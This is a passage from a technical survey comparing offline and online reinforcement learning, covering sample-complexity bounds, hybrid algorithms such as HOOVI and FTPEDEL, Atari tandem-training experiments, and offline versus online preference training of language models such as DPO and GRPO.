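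With regularization, the number of records needed grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work, though the new guarantee applies to the shortfall on the regularized objective. Liu and colleagues also use regularization and completeness to give the first sample-complexity guarantee for conservative Q-learning on problems too large to list state by state. Conservative Q-learning is a widely used offline algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the log.

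## How much interaction closes the gap

Online learners solve most of the hard instances above with very little interaction. On the ten-step combination lock, a learner finds the code after at most 30 failed episodes, and in Zanette's MDP, d+1 policies are enough to find the rewarding actions. However, these learners can change their policy after every episode. A hospital that needs approval for each new treatment policy can't do that, though it may manage five or ten changes. Offline and fully online learning are therefore the ends of a scale that runs from no policy changes to one per episode.

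### Building the dataset first

In reward-free exploration, the learner runs its episodes without seeing any rewards. It then receives a reward function and must return an ε-optimal policy for it without collecting more data. The second phase is ordinary offline learning, except that the learner chose how to collect the data.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this by treating every state at every step as a goal. For each goal, the algorithm sets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 for everything else. It runs a standard online algorithm on this problem and keeps the resulting policies, modified to pick a random action at the goal. To produce the final log, it repeatedly draws a stored policy at random and runs it for an episode.

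The ten-step lock has 11 states and therefore 110 goals. If the search for each goal succeeds, about one logged episode in 110 reaches the last chain state, where a random action is right one time in four. The lock then opens in about one logged episode in 440, compared with one in a million under a uniform behaviour policy. The behaviour policy stays fixed during logging, but the learner chose it after finding out how the transitions work.

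The guarantee covers any number of reward functions, including ones chosen after seeing earlier results. This is useful in practice because, as *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) notes, designers often write reward functions by hand and revise them when the learned behaviour is not what they intended. When there are too many states to list as goals, the learner in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) instead rewards itself for visiting state-action pairs whose features it is still uncertain about.

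Yin and colleagues describe a reward-free algorithm by Qiao and colleagues that needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes. This is H²S times the online rate for a single known reward function, or 1,000 times as many episodes with ten states and ten steps. A natural explanation for the extra factor of S is that a learner with a single reward function only has to estimate the average value of the next state, while a learner preparing for every reward function needs the whole distribution over S possible next states. The number of episodes is still polynomial, whereas collecting data with a policy fixed in advance can require exponentially many.

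### How many rounds of adaptation

The algorithm of Qiao and colleagues explores one step of the episode at a time and changes its plan only 2H times. For example, once the learner roughly knows the transitions of the first four steps, it can work out policies that reach each state at step five as often as possible, and run all of them in one round. On the lock, the learner finds one more action of the code in each round.

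Researchers measure adaptation in two ways. The switching cost is the number of times the learner changes its policy, where the learner may look at the data after every episode to decide whether to change. The batch complexity is the number of rounds when the learner fixes its checkpoints beforehand and looks at the data only at those points. Under a well-known doubling schedule, the number of policy changes grows only as log K over K episodes, but the schedule does not reduce batch complexity because the learner has to check the data after every episode.

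The table gives the number of rounds from the 2025 review by Yin and colleagues, without constant factors. A learner with regret of order √K performs well throughout learning, not only at the end.

| Problem | Goal | Rounds that suffice | Lower bound on rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Regret of order √K | H + log log K | H/log K + log log K |
| Finitely many states | A log for any reward function | 2H | H/log K |
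| Linear MDP | Regret of order √K | Growing as log K | H/log d + log log K |
| Linear MDP | A log for any reward function | H | H/log K |

The combination lock imposes the bound H/log K on every learner whose regret grows more slowly than K. This includes learners that explore first and then keep their best policy, so the bound also applies to reward-free exploration. It assumes that S is below A^(H/2). With more states, an exponential number of episodes is already polynomial in S, and a single round of random actions is enough.

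The log log K rounds keep regret low during learning. Suppose the learner has a million episodes. It first spends √K = 1,000 of them on exploration and discards every policy that the data show to be clearly worse than another. The remaining policies are all within about K^(−1/4) of the best, so the learner can afford a longer second stage of K^(3/4), or about 32,000 episodes, for roughly the same total regret. Stage k has K^(1−1/2ᵏ) episodes, and the fifth stage uses up the million. (The review prints the exponent as 1 − 1/k, which would take 11 stages and does not give log log K.)

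With H = 10, the regret formula therefore gives about 15 rounds instead of a million possible policy changes. Zhang and colleagues showed that a learner can achieve the best possible regret, up to logarithmic factors, in so few rounds. Most of these algorithms require an impractical amount of computation, even with finitely many states.

For linear MDPs, the reward-free algorithm in the table needs about d²H⁵/ε² episodes. An earlier one needed d³H⁵/(ν²ε²), where ν measures how easily the learner can reach the hardest feature direction and can be arbitrarily small. In known low-regret algorithms, the number of rounds still grows as log K, and Yin and colleagues list reducing it to log log K as an open problem.

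### A behaviour policy that is good only at the start

A learner may also start with a log or a behaviour policy and add data through online interaction. Xie and colleagues' lower bound implies that if the behaviour policy covers the optimal policy throughout the episode, combining offline and online learning gains little. They designed the algorithm HOOVI (hybrid offline/online value iteration) for a behaviour policy with a coverage ratio of at most C up to some step h\*, and no guarantee afterwards. Such a policy is like a chess player who has memorized good openings but plays the rest of the game badly.

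HOOVI spends half its episodes learning the later steps, by following the behaviour policy up to step h\* and then exploring optimistically. In the other half, it collects data from the behaviour policy up to step h\* and uses pessimistic planning to choose actions for these earlier steps. The planner needs a value for each state where the earlier steps can end, and this value must not exceed the reward the learner can obtain from there. HOOVI therefore uses a modified version of UCBVI that gives upper and lower value estimates and returns a policy whose value is at least the lower estimate in every state.

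For small ε, the number of episodes is about

(H²h\*SC + (H−h\*)³SAC²)/ε².

The left-hand term is the offline rate with one factor of H replaced by h\*. The right-hand term is the online rate for an episode of H−h\* steps, multiplied by C². The C² arises because exploration makes the learner accurate in the states the behaviour policy tends to reach. The optimal policy can reach some of them C times as often, so the learner needs an accuracy of ε/C there.

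A purely offline learner could complete the behaviour policy with random actions after step h\*, but the coverage ratio of the resulting policy could then be as high as C × A^(H−h\*). The table applies the formulas to H = 10, S = 10, A = 4, C = 2 and ε = 0.005, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Last covered step h\* | Offline, random actions afterwards | Online from scratch | HOOVI |
|---|---|---|---|
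| 8 | 13 billion | 1.6 billion | 0.7 billion |
| 5 | 820 billion | 1.6 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 52 trillion | 1.6 billion | 3.4 billion |

HOOVI beats both alternatives when C is well below A and the uncovered part of the episode is short. With h\* = 2, the learner is better off ignoring the behaviour policy.

### When only live episodes count

Xie and colleagues count every episode, including those that the behaviour policy generates. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano count only the live episodes that the learner has to add to the log, which is the more natural count for a company that already has years of records.

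An MDP with a start state, a common state and a rare state illustrates the benefit. In the start state, the best action earns 1 and leads to the common state with probability 1−√ε and to the rare state with probability √ε. The other two actions earn nothing, and each always leads to one of the other two states. In the common state, one of three actions is better than the others by a small margin Δ = 6ε. In the rare state, either the first or the second action earns ½, and the other two earn nothing. The log has plenty of data on everything except the first two actions in the rare state.

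For ε = 0.001, the three kinds of learner compare as follows:

- An offline learner has to guess in the rare state. In the worst case its expected loss is at least (3/16)√ε, or about 0.006, which is six times the permitted ε.
- An online learner without the log needs on the order of 1/Δ² episodes, about 28,000, to find the best action in the common state.
- A learner with both takes that action from the log and needs on the order of 1/ε live episodes, about 1,000, for the rare state.

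The figure of 1/ε follows from a general condition on the combined data. With finitely many states, and without constants and factors of H, every policy π must satisfy at every step

Σ dπ(s, a)²/N(s, a) ≤ max{(shortfall of π)², ε²},

where dπ is the policy's occupancy and N counts logged and live records together. Clearly bad policies therefore need less data than good ones. In the example, a policy that starts with the best action visits the rare state with probability √ε, so its squared occupancy there is about ε. Making ε/N at most ε² takes N = 1/ε records. A learner that knew about the large margin of ½ in the rare state would need only a handful.

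Using the log reduces the number of live episodes when Δ is below √ε. For Δ = 6ε, this means ε is below 1/36. With a larger Δ, an online learner could find the best action in the common state within 1/ε episodes without the log. The reduction also depends on not counting the data already in the log, which includes on the order of 1/Δ² records of the common state.

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that the general condition determines how many live episodes are needed in the worst case, up to factors of H and lower-order terms. Their algorithm, FTPEDEL, keeps a list of candidate policies, explores only where the log has too little data to compare them, and discards the worse ones. In the three-state example, it is proven to need at most on the order of 1/ε^(8/5) live episodes. This is worse than 1/ε, because the algorithm also has to learn how to reach the poorly covered places, but better than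 the 1/ε² of purely online learning. With an empty or useless log, FTPEDEL needs about as many episodes as a good online algorithm. It is impractical because its list of policies is exponentially long.

Hy-Q, which Song and colleagues proposed at about the same time, has the advantage of being computationally feasible because it needs no optimistic search. It repeatedly fits a value function to a mixture of logged and new data. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano point out that its guarantee does not improve when C\* is small and worsens as C\*² when C\* is large, so a poor log can make the guarantee worse than that for learning online from scratch.

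### Choosing between a log and live learning

A learner usually doesn't know how good its log is. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, study this problem for contextual bandits. They describe a log by two numbers, C and ρ, such that every candidate reward function f satisfies

(Eπ[f\* − f])^(2ρ) ≤ C × Eμ[(f\* − f)²].

Here f\* is the true reward function. The right-hand side measures f's error on the logged data, and the left-hand side measures its error for the target policy π. The usual coverage assumptions correspond to ρ = 1. When ρ is larger, a function that fits the logged data well can still have a substantial error for the target policy.

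With n logged records and m live rounds, the expected shortfall of any learner in the worst case is at least of order

min{ (Cd/n)^(1/(2ρ)), √(d/m) },

where d measures the complexity of the function class. As in the theorem of Xie and colleagues, mixing the two kinds of data does not improve the worst-case rate beyond the better of the two alone. The formula also shows how many live rounds a log is worth. For a million records with C = 10 and d = 20, it takes 100,000 live rounds to match the log if ρ = 1, but only about 1,400 if ρ = 2.

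Their algorithm does not need C or ρ as input. It learns one policy from the log and another from half of the live rounds, then uses the remaining rounds to test which earns more reward. This comparison adds an error of order 1/√m, which is negligible only when there are enough live rounds. In the example with ρ = 1 and four actions, the algorithm needs at least about 1,250 live rounds to match the lower bound up to logarithms and factors of A. Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave open whether an algorithm could do as well with fewer.

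All of these results assume that the log comes from the same MDP in which the learner now acts. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) notes that this assumption is common and studies logs from an MDP with different transitions. Suppose refitting the two-shift machine lowers the probability of wear in a hard shift from one half to one quarter. Starting hard is now worth 1.45, while starting gently is still worth 1.4. A learner that pools a large old log with a few new episodes will keep starting gently. A method that Qu and colleagues published in 2025 can handle such changes, but it requires advance knowledge of a minimum size for the difference between the old and new transitions, which the 2026 paper describes as unrealistic in many applications.

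### When a good dataset merely exists

The number of episodes in reward-free exploration grows with the number of states or features. Xie, Foster, Bai, Jiang and Kakade showed in 2022 that an online learner can avoid this growth in any MDP for which a well-covering data distribution exists, even if the learner never sees data from it and doesn't know what it is. They call the relevant quantity coverability. It is the smallest all-policy concentrability that any data distribution could achieve:

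C_cov = min over μ, max over π, s, a and h of dπ(s, a)/μ(s, a).

The distribution μ may differ from step to step, and no single policy has to be able to produce it. The best choice makes μ(s, a) proportional to the highest occupancy that any policy achieves at that pair. C_cov is then the sum of these highest occupancies at the step where the sum is largest. In the second shift of the two-shift machine, the highest occupancies are 1 for each action on a good machine and ½ for each action on a worn one, so C_cov is 3. The cautious operator's log, by comparison, had an all-policy concentrability of 25.

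At each step of the ten-step lock with four actions, an episode is either in one particular chain state or in the trap, so C_cov is at most 8. A uniform behaviour policy has a C\* of about a million on the same lock. Coverability depends only on the MDP, and it can be small even when no behaviour policy fixed in advance would give good coverage.

Low coverability helps an online learner by limiting how often it visits state-action pairs on which it has little data. A pair counts as poorly covered at a given step while the occupancies of all earlier policies there sum to less than C_cov × μ(s, a). Each new policy adds at most C_cov × μ(s, a), so the expected number of visits to the pair while it is poorly covered is at most 2C_cov × μ(s, a). Since μ sums to 1 over all pairs, the expected total is at most 2C_cov per step, regardless of the number of states or episodes. On the lock, this bound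 is 16. An optimistic learner either earns about as much as it predicts or discovers an error, and after these few visits its past data can rule out most errors in advance.

The 2022 theorem also requires Bellman completeness. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1 and F is the class of candidate value functions, the learner needs about

H²C_cov log |F|/ε²

episodes. As in offline learning, completeness lets the learner separate a candidate function's real squared error from chance.

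Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning*, replace completeness with a second class of functions, W, which must contain the ratio between the occupancies of any two policies that functions in F would recommend. Their algorithm, GLOW, checks whether a candidate's error averages to zero under every weighting in W, instead of squaring the error. The true value function's error averages to zero under any weighting, so one next state per record is enough.

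Early in learning, some of these ratios are infinite because the new policy reaches places no earlier policy reached. GLOW caps the ratios, which adds little error overall because the number of such surprises is limited. It needs about H⁴C_cov² log(|F||W|)/ε⁴ episodes. If W also contains the ratios between single policies and mixtures of policies, this falls to H²C_cov log(|F||W|)/ε², nearly the same as with completeness.

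GLOW is computationally inefficient because it has to search all of F for the most optimistic function that passes its checks. Amortila and colleagues show that a log covering an optimal policy makes the search easier. Their method repeatedly applies an offline algorithm to a mixture of the log and all new data, runs the policy it returns, and adds the resulting episodes to the new data. If the offline algorithm overestimates a policy that the log doesn't cover, running that policy supplies the missing data. The method works with any offline algorithm whose error stays under control when coverage is incomplete, including some that don't use pessimism.

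Amortila and colleagues left open whether coverability and realizability are enough for an online learner that has neither completeness nor density ratios. Foster and colleagues used decoy states to show that an offline learner needs more than a log that covers every policy and a class F that contains the true value function. If coverability and realizability are enough online, there is a gap between offline and online learning under nearly identical assumptions.

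## Tests of the gap in trained agents and language models

Unlike a lower bound, an experiment covers only a few algorithms on a few tasks. When an offline learner does worse than an online one, its log may lack the information it needs, which is the difficulty the lower bounds describe, or the log may contain enough information for a better algorithm to succeed. Several experiments were set up well enough to distinguish these two causes.

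### Two agents, one stream of data

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained game-playing agents in pairs. The active agent plays the game, and the passive agent learns only from the records of that play. Both use Double DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. The two networks have the same architecture but different random starting weights, and they train on the same batches in the same order. The design follows a 1963 experiment in which Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. The animal that controlled the movement developed adequate vision, and the other did not.

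On 57 Atari video games, with up to 200 million steps of play per run, the passive agent generally failed to learn from data that had been enough for its partner to learn. Pong was an exception, probably because it has only three actions and most of them have no lasting consequences. After 100 million steps, the two agents' networks ranked different actions highest in an average of more than 75% of states across the games. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some action values, and the error grew during training. The gap also appeared with a different type of agent and on much simpler control tasks.

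The log probably contained the necessary information, because it included the active agent's successful play. A learner that copied that agent's recent choices should have played about as well.

### What the controls rule out

One possible cause of the gap was bootstrapping, which can amplify an agent's errors. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent on the same targets as the active agent, calculated by the active network. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still performed far worse than the active agent in all but the easiest games.

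In another version, they copied a well-trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on data from the original's continued play. The copy's performance soon collapsed in most games. It collapsed even when the copy learned only to predict the total reward that followed each logged action, without bootstrapping. These predictions were accurate for the actions that the frozen agent usually took but poor for rare ones. An agent that always picks the action with the highest predicted value can choose badly if it overestimates even one action.

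Some actions can be very rare in such data. If an agent has 18 actions and picks one at random in 1% of steps, each action it does not prefer appears in about one in 1,800 visits to a state. The passive network has to extrapolate the values of most of these actions from other states and actions.

The other controls support this explanation:

- The passive agent did better relative to its partner when the active agent explored more. Random repetition of actions by the game itself, which adds no new choices to the data, made no substantial difference.
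- Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so it was not undertrained.
- When the two agents shared all layers of the network except the last, and only the last trained passively, the passive agent matched the active one.
- Replacing 10–20% of the passive agent's data with records of its own play reduced the gap substantially, and an even mixture closed it.

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main cause is function approximation combined with a fixed data distribution, and that bootstrapping only amplifies the problem. Their agents made no pessimistic correction for rarely tried actions, so the failure resembles that of plug-in planning on a bandit log where a bad arm had one lucky pull. The failure shows that ordinary deep Q-learning is unreliable on fixed data, but not how well the best offline algorithm could have done.

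### A simulation of the horizon rate

Yin and colleagues ran a small simulation alongside their 2020 lower bound, using an MDP with two states and two actions. One action keeps the agent in its current state, and the other moves it at random, with probabilities that change from step to step. The behaviour policy picks both actions equally often. They fixed the dataset at 2,048 episodes, varied the horizon, and repeated each run 100 times.

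The error in estimating a fixed policy's value grew in proportion to H, and the shortfall of the learned policy grew as H^1.5. The H^1.5 growth matches the rate H³/(d_m ε²), which makes ε proportional to H^1.5 when the number of episodes is fixed.

The simulation includes no online learner and does not vary the coverage, so it does not test the gap. Coverage is also very good in this MDP. The transition probabilities give every state-action pair an occupancy of at least about one sixth after the first few steps, so 1/d_m is about 6. Since SA is 4, the two formulas differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

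The instance is also far from the worst case. At H = 1,000, the learned policy fell short of the optimum by 0.11% on average, or at most 1.1 units of reward. Without its constants, the worst-case formula gives a shortfall of about 1,700 units, more than the largest possible return.

### The dispute over benchmarks

Researchers usually compare offline algorithms on public benchmarks, which combine logged datasets with a simulator for scoring the learned policies. Xiao and colleagues found that the promising results on these benchmarks almost always came from data logged by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They call this way of collecting data unrealistic and argue that it favours algorithms that exploit it, such as pessimistic ones. These logs have a small C\*, so they don't include the hard cases used in the lower bounds.

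They also cite two related criticisms from 2021, including Qin and colleagues' point that the benchmarks do not compare learned policies with the noise-free version of the behaviour policy. In the two-shift machine example, the operator who takes the optimal action in 90% of shifts earns 1.37 per episode on average. A learner that always takes this operator's most frequent action earns 1.4, the best possible value, without looking at any rewards. A learner can therefore beat the average return in the log just by removing the noise.

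Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a simple method does surprisingly well on the benchmarks. It estimates the value of the behaviour policy and improves that policy once, staying close to it. They suggested that both the environments and the behaviour policies happen to favour this approach.

Qin and colleagues proposed a benchmark, *NeoRL* (2021), with limited data from conservative policies, because real operators put safety first. A factory's log looks more like data from the noise-free policy than data with 10% random actions, and that policy is easy to copy but hard to improve on. They also recommend evaluating a policy on separate logged data before deploying it, but found this difficult with existing methods.

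*Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) still uses NeoRL, whose data it describes as narrow and limited, and trains on 1,000 episodes per dataset from policies of low, medium and high quality. Gao and colleagues followed NeoRL in 2025 with NeoRL2, whose tasks imitate industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with delayed effects and outside disturbances. The algorithm in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) achieved the best score on four of NeoRL2's seven datasets and the highest total. The strongest older method was TD3+BC, a 2021 algorithm that adds an imitation term to a standard learner. Staying close to the logged behaviour therefore remains a strong strategy on data meant to be realistic.

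Both 2026 papers compare offline algorithms with one another on these benchmarks. Measuring the gap would also require an online learner with the same number of episodes.

### Learning from preferences

Language models provide a more direct comparison. In preference training, people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. An offline method trains the model directly on these pairs. The best-known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which treats

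β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

as the reward of response y and fits the differences between paired responses. Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. An online method first fits a reward model to the pairs. It then repeatedly samples new responses from the current model, scores them with the reward model and trains on the scores.

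In reinforcement-learning terms, a prompt is a state and a whole response is a single action. "Online" has a weaker meaning here than in the theorems. The learner tries new actions, but their scores come from a reward model fitted to the same human judgements that the offline learner has.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training on four public datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A model with 11 billion parameters replaced human judges, and most of the trained models had 770 million. Both approaches used the same loss function. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the models trained online generally won more comparisons against a fixed opponent than those trained offline. The best online result was also higher on all four datasets,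 with larger differences on summarization and helpfulness.

They then adapted the tandem design by saving every response pair from an online run, shuffling the pairs, and using them as an offline dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run exactly, so the dataset contains everything the online learner had. Yet offline training on the shuffled pairs did little better than training on the original dataset, except on general chat, where it came much closer to the online result. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, which suggests that the pairs only need to come from a fairly recent version of the model.

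Better responses did not help much either. Offline training improved only slightly on the starting model when Tang and colleagues built the dataset from the final, high-performing online model. Data from near the starting model worked better, even though the final model's data covers a good policy and so should be close to ideal by the standard of C\*. As in the tandem experiments, the cause appears to be how the algorithm uses the data.

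These results depend on the loss function and model size. With a loss that only trains the model to imitate the better response in each pair, training on the shuffled data matched online training. As the models grew to 11 billion parameters, training on the shuffled data also came closer to online training on two of three datasets. Ordinary offline training closed the gap more slowly.

### Drifting towards responses outside the data

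*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason why coverage matters more for DPO than for online methods. Suppose there are three possible responses and the starting model never produces the third, so the dataset contains only the other two. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of those two responses' probabilities. If training lowers both by 10%, the loss does not change, and the freed probability goes to the third response, which may be terrible. An online learner samples from its current model, so it would encounter the third response and be penalized for departing from the starting model.

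Song and colleagues prove that DPO's guarantee requires the starting model to cover every possible policy. Online training with bounded rewards requires the starting model to cover only policies within a limited KL divergence of it.

A real language model gives every response some positive probability, so full coverage technically holds, but the coverage constant is too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model generates one at a time), there are about 10²⁴⁹ possible 53-token responses. The starting model must give at least one of them a probability of at most 1 in 10²⁴⁹, so the coverage constant is at least 10²⁴⁹.

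A method called HyPO tests this mechanism by adding fresh samples from the current model to DPO and using them only to limit the model's drift. Nobody scored these samples, so they carried no information about which responses are better. On a summarization task, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. Drift, measured by KL divergence, fell from 45 to 27 and from 69 to 49, respectively. HyPO still won less often than a standard online method, so drift explains only part of the difference.

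### Why more sampling helps without new judgements

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online and offline training reach the same solution if the reward model and the trained model can represent the same functions and optimization is exact. Sampling new responses should then bring no benefit. They tested this prediction on summarization, using DPO with the same settings, starting model and human data for both approaches. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest.

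Online training still did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, and this gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of human data varied. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used for online training hardly changed the result, which is evidence against the idea that redundant samples merely make optimization easier.

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a response is simpler than writing one. Checking that a route through a maze is good only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding the route requires knowing the right direction in every cell. A simple reward model can therefore be accurate with less data. Online training then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline training searches a much larger set of policies.

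In support, they found that a much smaller reward model picked good summaries almost as well as a full-sized one. They also predicted that the gap would disappear when writing is no harder than judging. For two-word summaries, online training gained only about 1 percentage point. It gained nothing when the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, because a judge would then have to know that summary and could copy it.

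Neither test is conclusive. Limiting summaries to two words also reduces the number of possible responses, so the data cover them better. A reward model without access to the human-written summary may be too inaccurate to help. The proposal still explains more of the results than any alternative considered. It also implies that the gap should disappear with enough human data, because the pairs alone would then determine the best policy.

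### When new feedback arrives

In mathematics and programming, a program can check each new answer, so online training brings in new information. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that generates the responses is updated. They trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems and on ordinary user requests. A program checked the mathematics answers, and an existing reward model scored the others. Their comparison includes GRPO, an online method that favours responses scoring above the average for their prompt.

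| Training | Update of the generating model | Math500, % correct | NuminaMath, % correct | AlpacaEval, % wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |
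| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 |

Offline training produced the lowest-scoring trained model on all three tests, trailing by about 2 to 5 percentage points in mathematics and by 22 or more on user requests. Occasional updates to the generating model worked about as well as updates at every step. Similarly, in the theory of learning in rounds, a learner can get most of the benefit of interaction from a limited number of policy changes.

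*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers an explanation in terms of coverage. With n comparisons from a fixed model, the error shrinks only as √(C/n), where C measures how poorly that model covers the best policy. An online learner needs a first batch of about C comparisons to improve its model somewhat, and then draws the next batch from the improved model, which covers the best policy better. Online learners have the same advantage in the lower bounds, and it requires new feedback on the new responses.

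### Where pretraining removes the worst case

The exponential lower bound for a behaviour policy fixed in advance assumes that the policy's designer knows nothing about the right actions. Pretraining gives a language model much of this information. A model that picks a suitable token 99% of the time gets through 100 tokens without a mistake in 37% of attempts, while a random choice between two tokens at each step would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The transitions are also known, because each new token is added to the text.

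Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 47.4% of the Math500 questions correctly before this training. On a problem that it solves in half of its attempts, a policy that keeps only the correct solutions, in the same proportions, has a coverage ratio of 2, however long those solutions are. For problems like this, the exponential bounds don't matter in practice, and the differences between offline and online training come from the algorithms and from moderate differences in coverage.

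If the starting model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, an online learner that only samples from its current model is about as badly off as an offline one. Lanchantin and colleagues skip a prompt whenever all the sampled answers are wrong, because DPO then has no better answer to train toward and GRPO gets no signal either. Progress on such problems depends on what the model learns from easier ones, or on more systematic exploration.
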